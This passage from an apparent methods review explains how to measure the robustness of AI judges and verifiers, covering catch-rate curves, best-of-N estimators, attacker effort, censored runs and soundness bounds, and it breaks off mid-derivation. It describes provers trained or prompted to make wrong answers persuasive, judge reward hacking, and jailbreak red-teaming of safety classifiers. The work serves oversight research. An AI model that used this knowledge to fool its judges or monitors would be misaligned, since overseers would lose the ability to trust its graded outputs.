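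Two measurements also can't show when the judges' catch rate fell, or whether it was still falling when training stopped. Later experiments with AI judges addressed this by taking measurements throughout training. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, for example, a before-and-after comparison would have shown a single drop, without revealing that a worse exploit had replaced the first.

### How to measure a curve

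These experiments, including their mistakes, suggest a procedure:

1. Choose questions with known answers, and use separate questions for tuning the prompts and for drawing the curve. Khan and colleagues kept the two apart, rating the debaters on one set and measuring judge accuracy on another.

2. Collect wrong answers only, and check that the prover is really defending them. Models trained to be honest sometimes concede when they have to argue for a falsehood, and a conceded answer is very easy to reject. Khan and colleagues found that rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt could cause concessions on another 3% of questions. They also limited the length of arguments, because their judge preferred longer ones. Without a limit, a curve may mostly measure length.

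3. Fix the acceptance threshold before optimization starts. Wen and colleagues counted a verdict as acceptance if the judge's confidence was above 50%, so "unsure" counted as rejection. Anyone who raises the threshold after seeing the optimized answers can make a fall in the catch rate disappear. The response scale matters as well. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), which challenged judges' verdicts in conversation at several levels of pressure, a single challenge usually flipped yes-or-no verdicts three to four times as often as ratings on a scale.

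4. Apply the same pressure to correct answers and plot the true-positive rate beside the catch rate. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), telling judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% when the answers came with persuasive explanations. That could have meant that they were rejecting everything more often, but they still accepted 11% more correct answers than they did with no explanations at all.

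5. Plot two judges separately. One is the judge that selects the answers or supplies the reward, and the other is a held-out judge that takes no part in the optimization. If both catch rates fall, the prover has probably learned something generally persuasive. If only the first falls, it has found a quirk.

6. Calculate intervals by resampling questions. Draw as many questions as there are in the test, with replacement, and recalculate the whole curve. After a thousand or more repeats, the middle 95% of values at each level of pressure form the interval.

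The fifth step can change the conclusion. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer raised a score from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying phrasing that the judge scored highly. Nobody had pointed it to this weakness, and the score alone could not distinguish the gain from real progress. Arnesen and colleagues checked their provers with an untrained GPT-4o as a second judge. Across the stages of training, the two judges' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for consultants, so much of what the consultants learned worked mainly on the judge that had trained them. A developer who uses that judge still has a problem, even if the same tactics would fail on another judge.

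Answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so it is better to resample questions than individual answers. With 200 questions, 100 wrong answers to each, and a false-positive rate of 10%, the standard error would be 0.2 percentage points if all 20,000 verdicts were independent. It would be 2.1 points if the judge always accepted or rejected all 100 answers to a question together. Real data fall somewhere in between. With human judges, it makes sense to resample the people as well, since some are much easier to fool than others.

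### The best-of-N estimator

A best-of-N curve does not need a fresh batch of answers for every N. The experimenter can draw one pool of *n* wrong answers to a question and have the judge rule on each. If the judge accepts *c* of them, the chance that N answers drawn from the pool without replacement are all rejected is

catch rate at N = C(*n* − *c*, N) / C(*n*, N)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

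Suppose the pool has 100 wrong answers, the judge accepts 2 of them, and the prover gets 10 tries. The judge catches the attempt only if both accepted answers are among the 90 left behind. The first is there with probability 90/100 and then the second with probability 89/99, so

C(98, 10) / C(100, 10) = (90 × 89) / (100 × 99) = 0.809

Putting a false-positive rate of 2% into the simpler formula (1 − *f*)<sup>N</sup> gives 0.817. The difference is small here, but the simpler formula overestimates the catch rate on average when *f* is estimated from a sample. The pool estimate is right on average, because any 10 answers from a pool of independent draws are statistically equivalent to 10 fresh ones. Khan and colleagues combined human verdicts in the same way, averaging over every possible group of a given size from the verdicts they had.

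The calculation has to be done for each question before averaging. Imagine two questions with 100 wrong answers each, where the judge accepts 4 answers to the first and none to the second. Pooling the questions gives the same 2% false-positive rate as before, but the curve is quite different:

| Tries (N) | 2 accepted on each question | 4 accepted on one, 0 on the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
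| 10 | 81% | 83% |
| 50 | 25% | 53% |

The second judge holds up better because extra tries are wasted on the question where none of the answers works.

A held-out judge needs a slightly different formula, since it doesn't choose the answer. Rank the pool by the selecting judge's score, with the best answer first and no ties. The answer in place *i* wins a random draw of N if the other N − 1 all come from below it, which has probability

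C(*n* − *i*, N − 1) / C(*n*, N)

The held-out catch rate is the sum of these probabilities over the answers that the held-out judge rejects. With four answers and N = 2, for example, the probabilities are 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. If the held-out judge accepts only the top-ranked answer, its catch rate falls from 75% at N = 1 to 50% at N = 2. If it accepts only the bottom-ranked answer, its catch rate rises from 75% to 100%, because that answer is never selected at N = 2.

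The estimator becomes unreliable as N approaches the pool size, *n*. At N = *n*, it can only be 0 or 1 for each question. The result is particularly easy to misread when the judge accepts none of the answers to a question. With a pool of 100, the formula then gives a catch rate of 100% for every N up to 100. But a judge with a 3% false-positive rate would also accept none about 5% of the time, and its real catch rate at N = 100 would be about 5%. It is safer to draw several times as many answers as the largest N on the curve.

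Reusing a pool also works only when the prover submits a single finished answer. In Khan and colleagues' consultancies, the argument selected in the first round affected the judge's question and everything that followed, so each value of N required new conversations. With RL, researchers can save similar effort by storing copies of the prover during one training run and testing them all on the same questions.

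### What to print with the curve

Published code helps, but it may not cover the curve. *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* reran six of Khan and colleagues' protocols with a script that they had released. This was a small test without the optimization for persuasiveness, so it could check whether debate helped but not how accuracy changed with N. To repeat a curve, another group would need:

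- the exact versions of the judge, the held-out judge and the prover, with the dates of the runs, since companies change or withdraw models (Khan and colleagues list both);
- the full prompts, the acceptance threshold and what each model could see, including whether the reward model had the source text;
- the unit of pressure and every setting that changed along with it, such as temperature;
- the rules for choosing questions, and how many answers the researchers dropped as concessions or for their length;
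- for each question, the number of wrong answers drawn and the number accepted by each judge, with the same counts for correct answers;
- for human judges, the time limit, pay, training and screening.

The counts per question matter most. They take up little space, and anyone who has them can recalculate the best-of-N curve and its intervals. If Khan and colleagues had printed them, other researchers could compare their own consultancy curves with the original without estimating values from a plot.

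### Cost and ranking

For AI judges, most of this testing takes a manageable amount of compute. A test with 200 questions and 100 wrong answers to each needs 20,000 answers, which is five times the size of one of Lyu and colleagues' audits but only about a quarter of what their prover wrote in a single training run. Adding a held-out judge doubles the number of verdicts but needs no new answers. A full RL curve takes more compute because it requires training the prover, but if the developer is going to do that anyway, the only extra work is testing the stored copies.

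The objection is much stronger for human judges. Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human work to measure two points in each of three settings, or about 25 hours per point. A six-point curve in one setting would take about as long as their whole study. It may be better to measure human judges at two or three well-separated levels of pressure and use an AI judge to estimate the curve between them, as long as the AI and human results agree at the levels where both are measured.

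The other complaint is that curves are hard to rank. A leaderboard needs one number per judge, and two curves can cross. This could happen if judge A had a 1% chance of accepting any wrong answer, while judge B never accepted a wrong answer on four questions out of five but had a 10% chance of accepting each wrong answer on the fifth.

| Tries (N) | Judge A's catch rate | Judge B's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
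| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 87% |
| 20 | 82% | 82% |
| 100 | 37% | 80% |

Judge A is better against a prover that gets one try, and judge B is much better against a prover that gets a hundred. If the experimenter averaged accuracy over the curve, which judge ranked higher would depend on where the experimenter chose to stop. Ranking judges at a stated pressure close to the intended use seems more honest. A company that plans to draw 16 answers per question can compare catch rates at N = 16, as long as it fixes this number before seeing the results.

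Someone who doesn't know how many tries the prover will make could instead ask how many it takes to bring the catch rate down to 50%. Judge A's catch rate reaches 50% after 69 tries. Judge B's never falls that low, because on most questions no deceptive answer would fool it.

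## The view that the cost of fooling the judge should be reported

A defender may know how low a catch rate they can tolerate and want to know how much effort would push the judge below it. For that they read the catch-rate curve sideways. In the simplest best-of-N case, the number of tries that brings the catch rate down to *c* is

N = ln *c* / ln(1 − *f*)

With *c* at 50%, this is about 0.69/*f*.

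A cost has some practical advantages over a catch rate. The defender can compare it with the resources an attacker has, or with what the deception would be worth. Different protections can also be measured in the same unit. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) measures a chatbot's safeguards in hours of red-team work. The testers keep their accounts even when the system would have banned them, and the developer adds the time a real attacker would have spent getting round the ban. Measuring a cost can also take little work, because the experimenter can stop as soon as the judge fails.

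It matters whether the attacker has to do the work once or for every answer. Best-of-N takes the same effort again for each new question, whereas a trained prover, or a trick that works on any question, takes a lot of effort to develop and almost none to reuse. A judge that takes 1,000 tries to fool on each question may therefore offer more protection than one that an attacker can fool on every question after 10,000 tries in total.

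### Minutes of human work

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used this measure on a simpler kind of judge. Their system wrote the next sentence of a story, and a classifier had to reject any sentence in which a character was injured. Contractors tried to write injurious sentences that the classifier would accept, and the researchers trained new classifiers on the successful attacks. They did this for three rounds, using handwritten attacks, machine paraphrases of those, and rewrites that contractors made with a tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements.

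| Average time per successful attack | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

(The ranges are 95% intervals.)

The extra training roughly doubled the work attackers needed to fool the classifier, but an ordinary test set didn't show this improvement. Every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious sentences in that set, a catch rate of about 99.9%. A contractor could beat a classifier with that catch rate in under half an hour, which is probably the best argument for reporting how much effort it takes to fool a judge.

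In their main test, which used the tool, Ziegler and colleagues divided the total time contractors spent attacking a classifier, including failed attempts, by the number of successes. Each day they assigned each contractor a random classifier without revealing which, and they gave each classifier about the same total effort. Collecting an equal number of successes for each classifier could have biased the comparison, because some contractors were better than others against particular classifiers.

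The time needed still depends on the attackers and their tools. The tool alone cut it by more than a third. The average time per success also doesn't distinguish borderline failures from serious ones. Successful attacks on the final classifier tended to be milder, with injuries that the text only implied, but the researchers found more blatant ones when they used the tool themselves.

Researchers now report how long testers spend attacking filters that block dangerous requests to chatbots. These filters don't judge whether an answer is correct, but they face the same kind of attacker, who tries again after each rejection. The testers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) spent thousands of hours on one such filter. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time UK AI Security Institute testers needed for some models rose from minutes to hours within six months, though they still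 got past every system.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expressed the effort in dollars and found that costs differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. Their estimates assume an attacker who combines known techniques at random. Experts succeeded much more often per attempt, so getting past the same safeguards would cost them a different amount.

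### Training steps to an exploit

Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to judges of answers, with RL steps in place of minutes. Their experiment is a game played over several rounds on grade-school mathematics problems. In each round, they train a fresh judge to score correct solutions above wrong ones, then train a fresh prover against that judge. The prover is one model with two prompts. In its *helpful* role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the judge, and in its *sneaky* role it is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince the judge. Solutions from both roles go into the training data for the next round's judge. Nothing else changes between rounds, and the judge and prover never train on the same problems.

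In later rounds, the sneaky prover took more steps to become both wrong and convincing. But the sneaky and helpful roles shared the same weights, so training for one could have hindered the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore ran three separate attacks without a helpful role, against judges of several sizes from five rounds of the game.

| Attack | Reward for an answer | What counts as success |
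|---|---|---|
| Signed | If it scores above the batch average, the difference, with a minus sign if the answer is correct; otherwise −1 | 95% of answers are wrong, and the wrong ones score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| Gated | The judge's score if the answer is wrong; −2 if it is correct | The same |
| Score only | The judge's score, whether the answer is right or wrong | Fewer than 20% of answers are correct |

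The score-only attack is the closest to ordinary training against a judge, because it never rewards answers for being wrong. The prover learns to give wrong answers only because they are an easier way to get a high score.

The paper gives the exact number of steps only in a plot. According to its text, the attacks took longer against judges from later rounds, and larger judges were harder to exploit. A judge with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to the signed and score-only attacks until round 4. After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a judge with a hundredth of the prover's computing power.

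Size didn't always help, though, since a judge as large as the prover became no more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a judge like itself, but they can't rule out poor training settings as the cause.

The result is harder to interpret because, to succeed in the signed and gated attacks, the sneaky prover must match the score of the helpful prover's correct answers. An attack can therefore take longer either because the judge scores wrong answers lower or because it scores correct ones higher. At a fixed acceptance cut-off, only lower scores for wrong answers raise the catch rate.

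A judge that is hard to fool with one attack may still be easy to fool with another. When Kirchner and colleagues trained judges on answers from score-only provers, the judges became harder to fool with that attack, but only sometimes with the other two. When they used the gated reward in the game itself, fooling the judge took fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1. They think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly adopted different styles, which a very small model could tell apart. The judge could then learn to recognize the sneaky prover's style instead of its errors, which wouldn't help against a prover with a new style.

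They also tested the judges with a balanced form of best-of-N. For each problem, they mixed equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the helpful prover and took the one the judge scored highest. Later provers solved more problems, so without this balance the judge would have looked better just because there were fewer wrong solutions. The chosen solution was correct more often in later rounds. This shows better selection among honest attempts, since the wrong solutions were the helpful prover's natural mistakes. It is a milder test than the RL attacks.

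The human results have two parts, which differ greatly in quality. In the main study, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments of solutions from the helpful prover, the prover before the game, and a prover that Kirchner and colleagues had trained only for correctness. Over successive rounds, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, while training for correctness alone made solutions harder to check.

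The evidence on sneaky solutions comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors. They caught a fairly high share of the wrong solutions, but the share fell in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and could have learned or grown tired. Learning would have raised the catch rate, but fatigue could explain the fall. If the fall is real, the game made the small judge harder to fool while producing wrong answers that were better at fooling people. The number of RL steps needed to fool a model judge would then be a poor guide to how hard a human judge is to fool.

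### Onset and plateau

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of this kind, also using grade-school mathematics. Wang trained provers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against language-model judges with 0.6 to 8 billion, in 12 judge–prover pairs and 42 runs. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and its confidence that the solution was correct was the prover's reward. For each pair, Wang set the acceptance cut-off before training so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers.

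Judges start with different false-positive rates, so Wang measured how much each one deteriorated with the *fooled fraction*:

*h* = (FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀)

Here FPR is the current false-positive rate and FPR₀ is the rate before training. Equivalently, *h* is the share of its original catch rate that the judge has lost, or 1 minus the ratio of the current catch rate to the original one. If a judge that caught 80% of wrong answers now catches 40%, *h* is 0.5.

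The onset is the step at which *h* first reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, and stays there for two consecutive five-step windows. The plateau is the average *h* over steps 101 to 150. The table shows four judges with the smaller prover.

| Judge | AUC before training | Catch rate before | Catch rate, steps 101–150 | Plateau | Onset in each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 83.9% | 53% | 0.37 | 119, >150, >150, >250 |
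| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 71.8% | 24% | 0.67 | 34, 40, 48, 56 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 73.5% | 14% | 0.82 | 21, 23, 27, 34 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 73.2% | 11% | 0.85 | 22, 25, 26, 26 |

(">150" means that the run ended after 150 steps without an onset.)

The Qwen 3B judge started with a slightly higher catch rate than the Llama judge, but the difference is too small to mean much, and someone choosing between them on starting catch rates would have treated them as equals. The Llama judge lasted about 70% longer under optimization pressure and then kept more of its catch rate, finishing well ahead.

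The answers that fooled the judges looked like ordinary solutions. In a sample of 220, the most common first error was a wrong approach to the problem (127), followed by an arithmetic slip (54). The Qwen 7B judge accepted one solution whose only mistake was adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. Some of the judges' apparent failures were grading errors. Wang checked 300 accepted answers that the automatic grader had marked wrong and found that 17 were correct. Twelve of the 17 came from the Qwen 7B judge with the larger prover, and a more lenient grader lowered that pair's plateau from 0.41 to 0.37.

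None of the 12 pairs improved the prover's accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points, averaged over runs. When Wang kept the other settings the same but rewarded the larger prover for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judge caused the lack of progress for at least that prover. The smaller prover made no clear gain with either reward.

Judges with a higher AUC before training tended to have a lower plateau. The rank correlation over the 12 pairs was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. This interval is somewhat too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent, though many share a judge or a prover. The correlation between AUC and onset (at *h* = 0.3) was weaker, at 0.51, and its interval, from −0.18 to 0.92, includes zero. So AUC may predict how badly a judge will fail better than how soon, which is the reverse of the pattern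 for exposure.

Wang mainly asked whether a judge fails quickly because it is weak or because its advantage over the prover is small. Two comparisons that Wang chose in advance favour the first explanation. The Qwen 3B judge had a larger advantage over the smaller prover than the Qwen 7B judge had over the larger one, yet it reached onset 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison went the same way, with a ratio of about 1.9. But 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. The only judge smaller than its prover was also about as good as the prover at solving the problems, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are less capable than their provers.

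Wang also looked for a better predictor than AUC. Of eight candidates, the best on the first eight pairs was the calibration slope, which measures how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's raw score. Its absolute rank correlation with the plateau was 0.95, against 0.76 for AUC. Wang then fixed the prediction formulas before training the smaller prover against three new judges. AUC predicted the order of the three plateaus correctly, with an average error of 0.095. The calibration slope reversed one pair and had an average error of 0.188. The test is inconclusive, because a random ordering of three judges would be right one time in six.

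### When nobody fools the judge

Three of the four runs with the Qwen 7B judge ended before onset. Statisticians call these observations *right-censored*, meaning that the event, if it ever happens, comes after observation ends. *PhAIL* (2026), a robot benchmark, treats its timed-out attempts this way because the robot was still working when the time limit was reached, so the true time is longer than the recorded one.

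A run in which the prover never fools the judge doesn't prove that the judge is safe, because a longer run might succeed. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) trained a prover against a specially fine-tuned judge that had done well on fixed test answers. The rewards tracked true correctness for about 450 training iterations, then rose without a matching rise in correctness, and training eventually collapsed. If the researchers had stopped at 300 iterations, they would have recorded no exploit.

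An attack on the judge may also fail because the attacker is weak. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, partly reproduced Kirchner and colleagues' game with small open models. They ended the experiment in round 4, when the sneaky prover could not match the helpful prover's scores in eight passes through the training problems. Their judge may have become robust by then, but a better attacker might well have succeeded, since the prover was a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 whose helpful version solved only 22% of the test problems after the game.

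Censored runs still carry information, and the worst thing to do is to drop them. For the Qwen 7B judge, dropping them would leave a single onset at step 119. Pretending that each unfinished run reached onset at its last step gives a geometric mean of 161, which is still too low. Wang assumed that the logarithm of the onset follows a normal distribution, with a different mean for each pair and the same spread for all. A run with an onset at step *t* then contributes the probability density at *t*, and a run that stopped at step *T* contributes the probability of an onset after *T*:

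1 − Φ((ln *T* − μ) / σ)

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-onset, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The values of μ and σ that best explain all the runs together put the typical onset for this pair at step 192.

The figure of 192 is questionable because the model assumes every run eventually reaches onset. This judge's average plateau was 0.37, below the threshold of 0.5, so some runs might never have reached it. The shared spread also fits this pair badly. Under the fitted values, only about 12% of runs would pass step 250 without reaching onset, yet one of the four did, while another reached onset at step 119.

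The *restricted mean* is a safer summary because it doesn't depend on what happens after the runs end. It is the average number of steps before the judge is fooled, with any run longer than a fixed limit counted as that limit. With a limit of 150 steps, it is 142 for the Qwen 7B judge and 26 for the Qwen 3B judge. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a closely related measure to compare systems that eventually fail equally often but after different amounts of effort.

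When runs stop at different times, a *Kaplan–Meier curve* uses each one for as long as it lasted. Suppose five testers attack a judge for up to ten hours. One succeeds after two hours, one has to leave after three, one succeeds after five, and the other two never succeed. Four of the five got past the two-hour mark without success. Of the three who were still working at the five-hour mark, two got past it. The estimated chance that the judge survives five hours is

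4/5 × 2/3 = 53%

Leaving out the tester who went home would give 50%, and counting them as having failed for the full ten hours would give 60%. The restricted mean is the area under this curve up to the time limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports both the curve and the restricted mean for language-model agents.

The method assumes that people stop for reasons unrelated to their chances of success. This is reasonable when the experimenter fixes the number of steps in advance, but red-teamers often give up because they are stuck, and a few may stop because they have found an attack they would rather keep to themselves. Rewards also affect how far people go. *Constitutional Classifiers* notes that its testers were paid once they had extracted half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks, and that they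 were only a subset of potential attackers.

Even with no successes at all, it is possible to give a lower bound. If *n* independent runs all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a run succeeds is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With four runs this is 53%, so four unbroken runs are consistent with a judge that fails more than half the time. With ten it is 26%. If successes arrive at a constant rate, *H* hours of attack without one mean that the average time to a success is probably at least *H*/3, so three thousand hours without a success would support a claim of at least about a thousand hours per success. The constant rate is a generous assumption, because attackers learn. Timm and colleagues also report lower bounds for the two models that they couldn't break, and warn that the true cost could be any amount higher. These bounds apply only to the attack that the experimenters ran, and can't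 be used to calculate what a different attack would cost.

### How the threshold changes the ranking

Any figure for how hard a judge is to fool depends on what counts as fooling it, and a different definition can rank the judges differently. In the previous section's example, judge B's catch rate falls below 90% after 7 tries and judge A's after 11, but only judge A's ever falls below 75%, after 29 tries.

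In a more troubling case from Wang's results, the judge that looks harder to fool is less accurate at both ends of the curve. The figures are for the larger prover.

| | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate before training | 54% | 36% |
| Steps until the judge loses half its catch rate | 45 | 37 |
| Steps until it accepts half of all wrong answers | 0 | More than 0, probably under 23 |
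| False-positive rate, steps 101–150 | 91% | 78% |

The Llama judge accepted more than half of all wrong answers before training began, so by an absolute threshold, fooling it takes no training. It appears to take longer to fool when measured by the fooled fraction, which tracks how quickly a judge loses whatever ability it had. That measure is useful for studying the effects of training, but a defender cares about how many wrong answers get through and should use an absolute catch rate.

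A threshold close to the plateau causes a different problem, because small random differences then decide whether a run crosses it early, late or never. With *h* = 0.5, the Qwen 7B judge seemed to last much longer against the smaller prover (192 steps) than against the larger one (90). Under a rule Wang had set in advance, this was a real effect of prover size. But with *h* = 0.3, the figures were 49 and 45, a difference that could easily have been chance, so Wang rejected that conclusion. With *h* = 0.7, no run with this judge reached onset. The judges ranked in the same order for each prover at 0.3 and 0.5, but the apparent gaps between them changed a lot. Against the smaller prover, the Qwen 7B judge lasted about twice as long as the Llama 8B judge at 0.3 and more than four times as long at 0.5.

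Published figures for the effort needed to fool a judge use very different thresholds. Lyu and colleagues counted an exploit after a rise of five percentage points, Deng and colleagues waited until half the answers were exploits, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) required half the score of an unguarded model. A defender who reads that a judge lasted 100 steps therefore also needs to know the threshold. It is better still to report how many steps it took for the catch rate to fall to several absolute levels, such as 90%, 75% and 50%, and to mark the runs in which it never fell that far.

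## The view that only a bound on every adversary will do

A catch-rate curve covers only the attacks that somebody ran. A drop in the catch rate shows that the judge has a weakness, but the attackers may have missed one if the rate stays high. Kirchner and colleagues call their three attacks far from complete and say they know of no simple way to test a judge against every sneaky prover.

People who want a bound think this gap matters most for the systems that oversight is meant for. A prover more capable than its testers could find an argument that none of them would think of. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that oversight matters most when nobody knows whether any AI model is trustworthy. On this view, the only adequate evidence is a proof that the judge rarely accepts wrong answers, whatever the prover does. The proof has to be based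 on how the judge checks answers, because nobody can list every possible prover.

### Completeness and soundness

The definitions come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak judge questions a prover with unlimited computing power. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, give the standard form for claims that are either true or false:

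- **Completeness:** there is a prover that, for every true claim, gets the judge to accept with probability at least 1 − ε<sub>c</sub>.
- **Soundness:** for every prover and every false claim, the judge accepts with probability at most ε<sub>s</sub>.

The completeness error and the soundness error, ε<sub>s</sub>, must each be at most 1/3, and repetition can make them much smaller. Completeness requires only one honest prover, while soundness must hold for every prover. Soundness therefore guarantees a catch rate of at least 1 − ε<sub>s</sub> at any optimization pressure, and completeness rules out a judge that rejects everything.

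Shu and colleagues give an example with two networks of points and lines. The prover claims that they are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The judge secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy carries no information about where it came from, so the prover can only guess. Its chance of guessing right 23 times in a row is 2<sup>−23</sup>, or about 1 in 8.4 million.

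Optimization doesn't help this prover, because it can't predict the judge's coin tosses. A language-model judge has fixed weaknesses that a prover can search for, but this prover can pass only by luck. Its chance of passing at least once grows if it can start again with a new review, and over 1,000 reviews that chance would be about 1 in 8,400.

Kirchner and colleagues adapt the definitions to written solutions. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the judge accepts every solution. Soundness means that the judge rejects every wrong solution from any prover in the same model family. They limit soundness to one family because a developer only needs protection from the kind of model whose answers it uses.

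Kim and Lee change both definitions. Their definition of completeness applies only to the problems that the prover gets right, since a prover can fail on some problems and still give checkable solutions to others. Their definition of soundness covers every possible wrong solution, whoever wrote it. Both papers prove that these properties correspond to an equilibrium of an idealized training game, but neither proves that training real models will reach that equilibrium.

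Kirchner and colleagues don't expect perfect soundness from a neural network. In their experiments, they require only a low false-positive rate on wrong answers produced with "limited amounts of optimization". This relaxed soundness is one point on a curve of catch rate against optimization pressure. It is reasonable to measure, but it drops the requirement that the bound hold for every prover, which was the reason for wanting soundness.

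### Building a bound from small checks

Zhang and colleagues prove a soundness bound for a human judge who sometimes makes mistakes. The judge runs a series of checks on one fixed claim, and each check needs two numbers. The *false-pass bound*, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the judge carries out the check correctly. The *execution bound*, *c*, is the lowest chance that the judge does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the judge gets wrong, so its chance of passing is at most

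*q̄* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The judge keeps an evidence score that starts at 1 and divides it by *q̄* after each pass. A failure sets the score to zero and ends the review. The judge accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ.

Suppose the claim is false and the current score is *M*. The score rises to *M*/*q̄* with probability at most *q̄* and otherwise drops to zero, so its expected next value is at most *M*. A score that starts at 1, never goes below zero and never rises on average reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ. The chance of accepting a false claim is therefore at most δ, even if the prover adapts every reply to the conversation so far.

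True claims need a guarantee too. If an honest prover replies adequately with probability at least *a* in each round, the judge accepts a true claim after *K* checks with probability at least (*ac*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Extra checks make the judge less likely to accept a false claim, but they also give a true claim more chances to be rejected.

Checking the product of two matrices suits this method well. A randomized test exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a person running five such tests would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. Multiplying the matrices by hand is exact in principle, but human error means the bound on false acceptance is 6.2%, which is above the 5% target. These figures depend on assumed rates of human error, and multiplying by hand would also meet the target if it were somewhat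 easier than assumed.

Their other example is much less encouraging. A prover claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which means that it meets 100 requirements. The judge checks requirements at random, so a schedule with one conflict passes a correct check 99% of the time. If the judge carries out 90% of checks correctly, *q̄* is 0.991, and limiting false acceptance to 5% takes

ln 0.05 / ln 0.991 ≈ 332 checks

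Zhang and colleagues allow the judge only 20 checks. Going through the whole list twice would take 200 and, at the same reliability, miss a conflict at most 1% of the time. Whether the judge goes through the list once or twice, the guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule is practically zero, because the guarantee assumes that any mistaken check might cause a rejection. Random checks work well when each one has a good chance of exposing an error, so a long argument with a single flaw is a hard case for them.

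### Why a fool rate is not a bound

Zhang and colleagues also tested a language-model judge against deliberate deception, using the 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received the correct answer but had to defend a wrong one to Claude Haiku 4.5 for up to 12 rounds. In a second version, the prover also learned that the judge was a smaller model and had instructions to keep its defence convincing. The difference in how often the two versions fooled the judge could easily be chance (p = 0.307).

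The same pair of models had also worked on these questions, and on multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, without any instruction to deceive.

| Wrong answers | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|
| Deliberate, simple instructions | 12 of 198 (6.1%) |
| Deliberate, strategic instructions | 18 of 198 (9.1%) |
| Prover's own mistakes, GPQA Diamond | 7 of 47 (14.9%) |
| Prover's own mistakes, Humanity's Last Exam | 134 of 417 (32.1%) |

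Zhang and colleagues state that the two fool rates do not estimate *q*, because they cover only two strategies, not every adaptive prover. The judge also chose its own questions and ran no check with a known chance of exposing an error.

In the lower half of the table, honest mistakes fooled this judge more often than deliberate deception did, which is another reason for caution. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The prover made honest mistakes on questions it found hard, which the judge probably found hard too, while the deception tests covered all 198 questions. But an attacker who could choose the questions would also choose hard ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the judge accepted only 25.0% of the prover's correct answers, slightly less than the share of wrong answers it accepted.

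### A ceiling on inflated scores

Zhou derives two bounds for language-model judges and tests them in the self-play experiment described earlier, where a model with 4 billion parameters trained on its own verdicts. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems, judged them, and was then trained to favour the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou restricted the model's reasoning when it wrote answers, to keep their accuracy low. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%.

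Other judges, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers afterwards.

| Judge | False-positive rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the model's own judge | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

(These figures come from one of three runs. Over all three, the panel's rate rose to 65% on average.)

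The prover had learned to persuade judges in general, although the much smaller rise for Llama suggests that some of what it learned was specific to Qwen. Using the panel as the reward didn't help. The panel's false-positive rate rose from 41% to 73%, and the 14B judge's rose from 56% to 85%, even though that judge took no part in the training. Zhou's explanation is that all these judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so making answers more plausible fools them together.

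The first bound concerns how far a judge's pass rate can exceed the prover's true accuracy. If the prover is correct on a share *a* of problems, the pass rate is

*a* × TPR + (1 − *a*) × FPR

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Subtracting *a* gives

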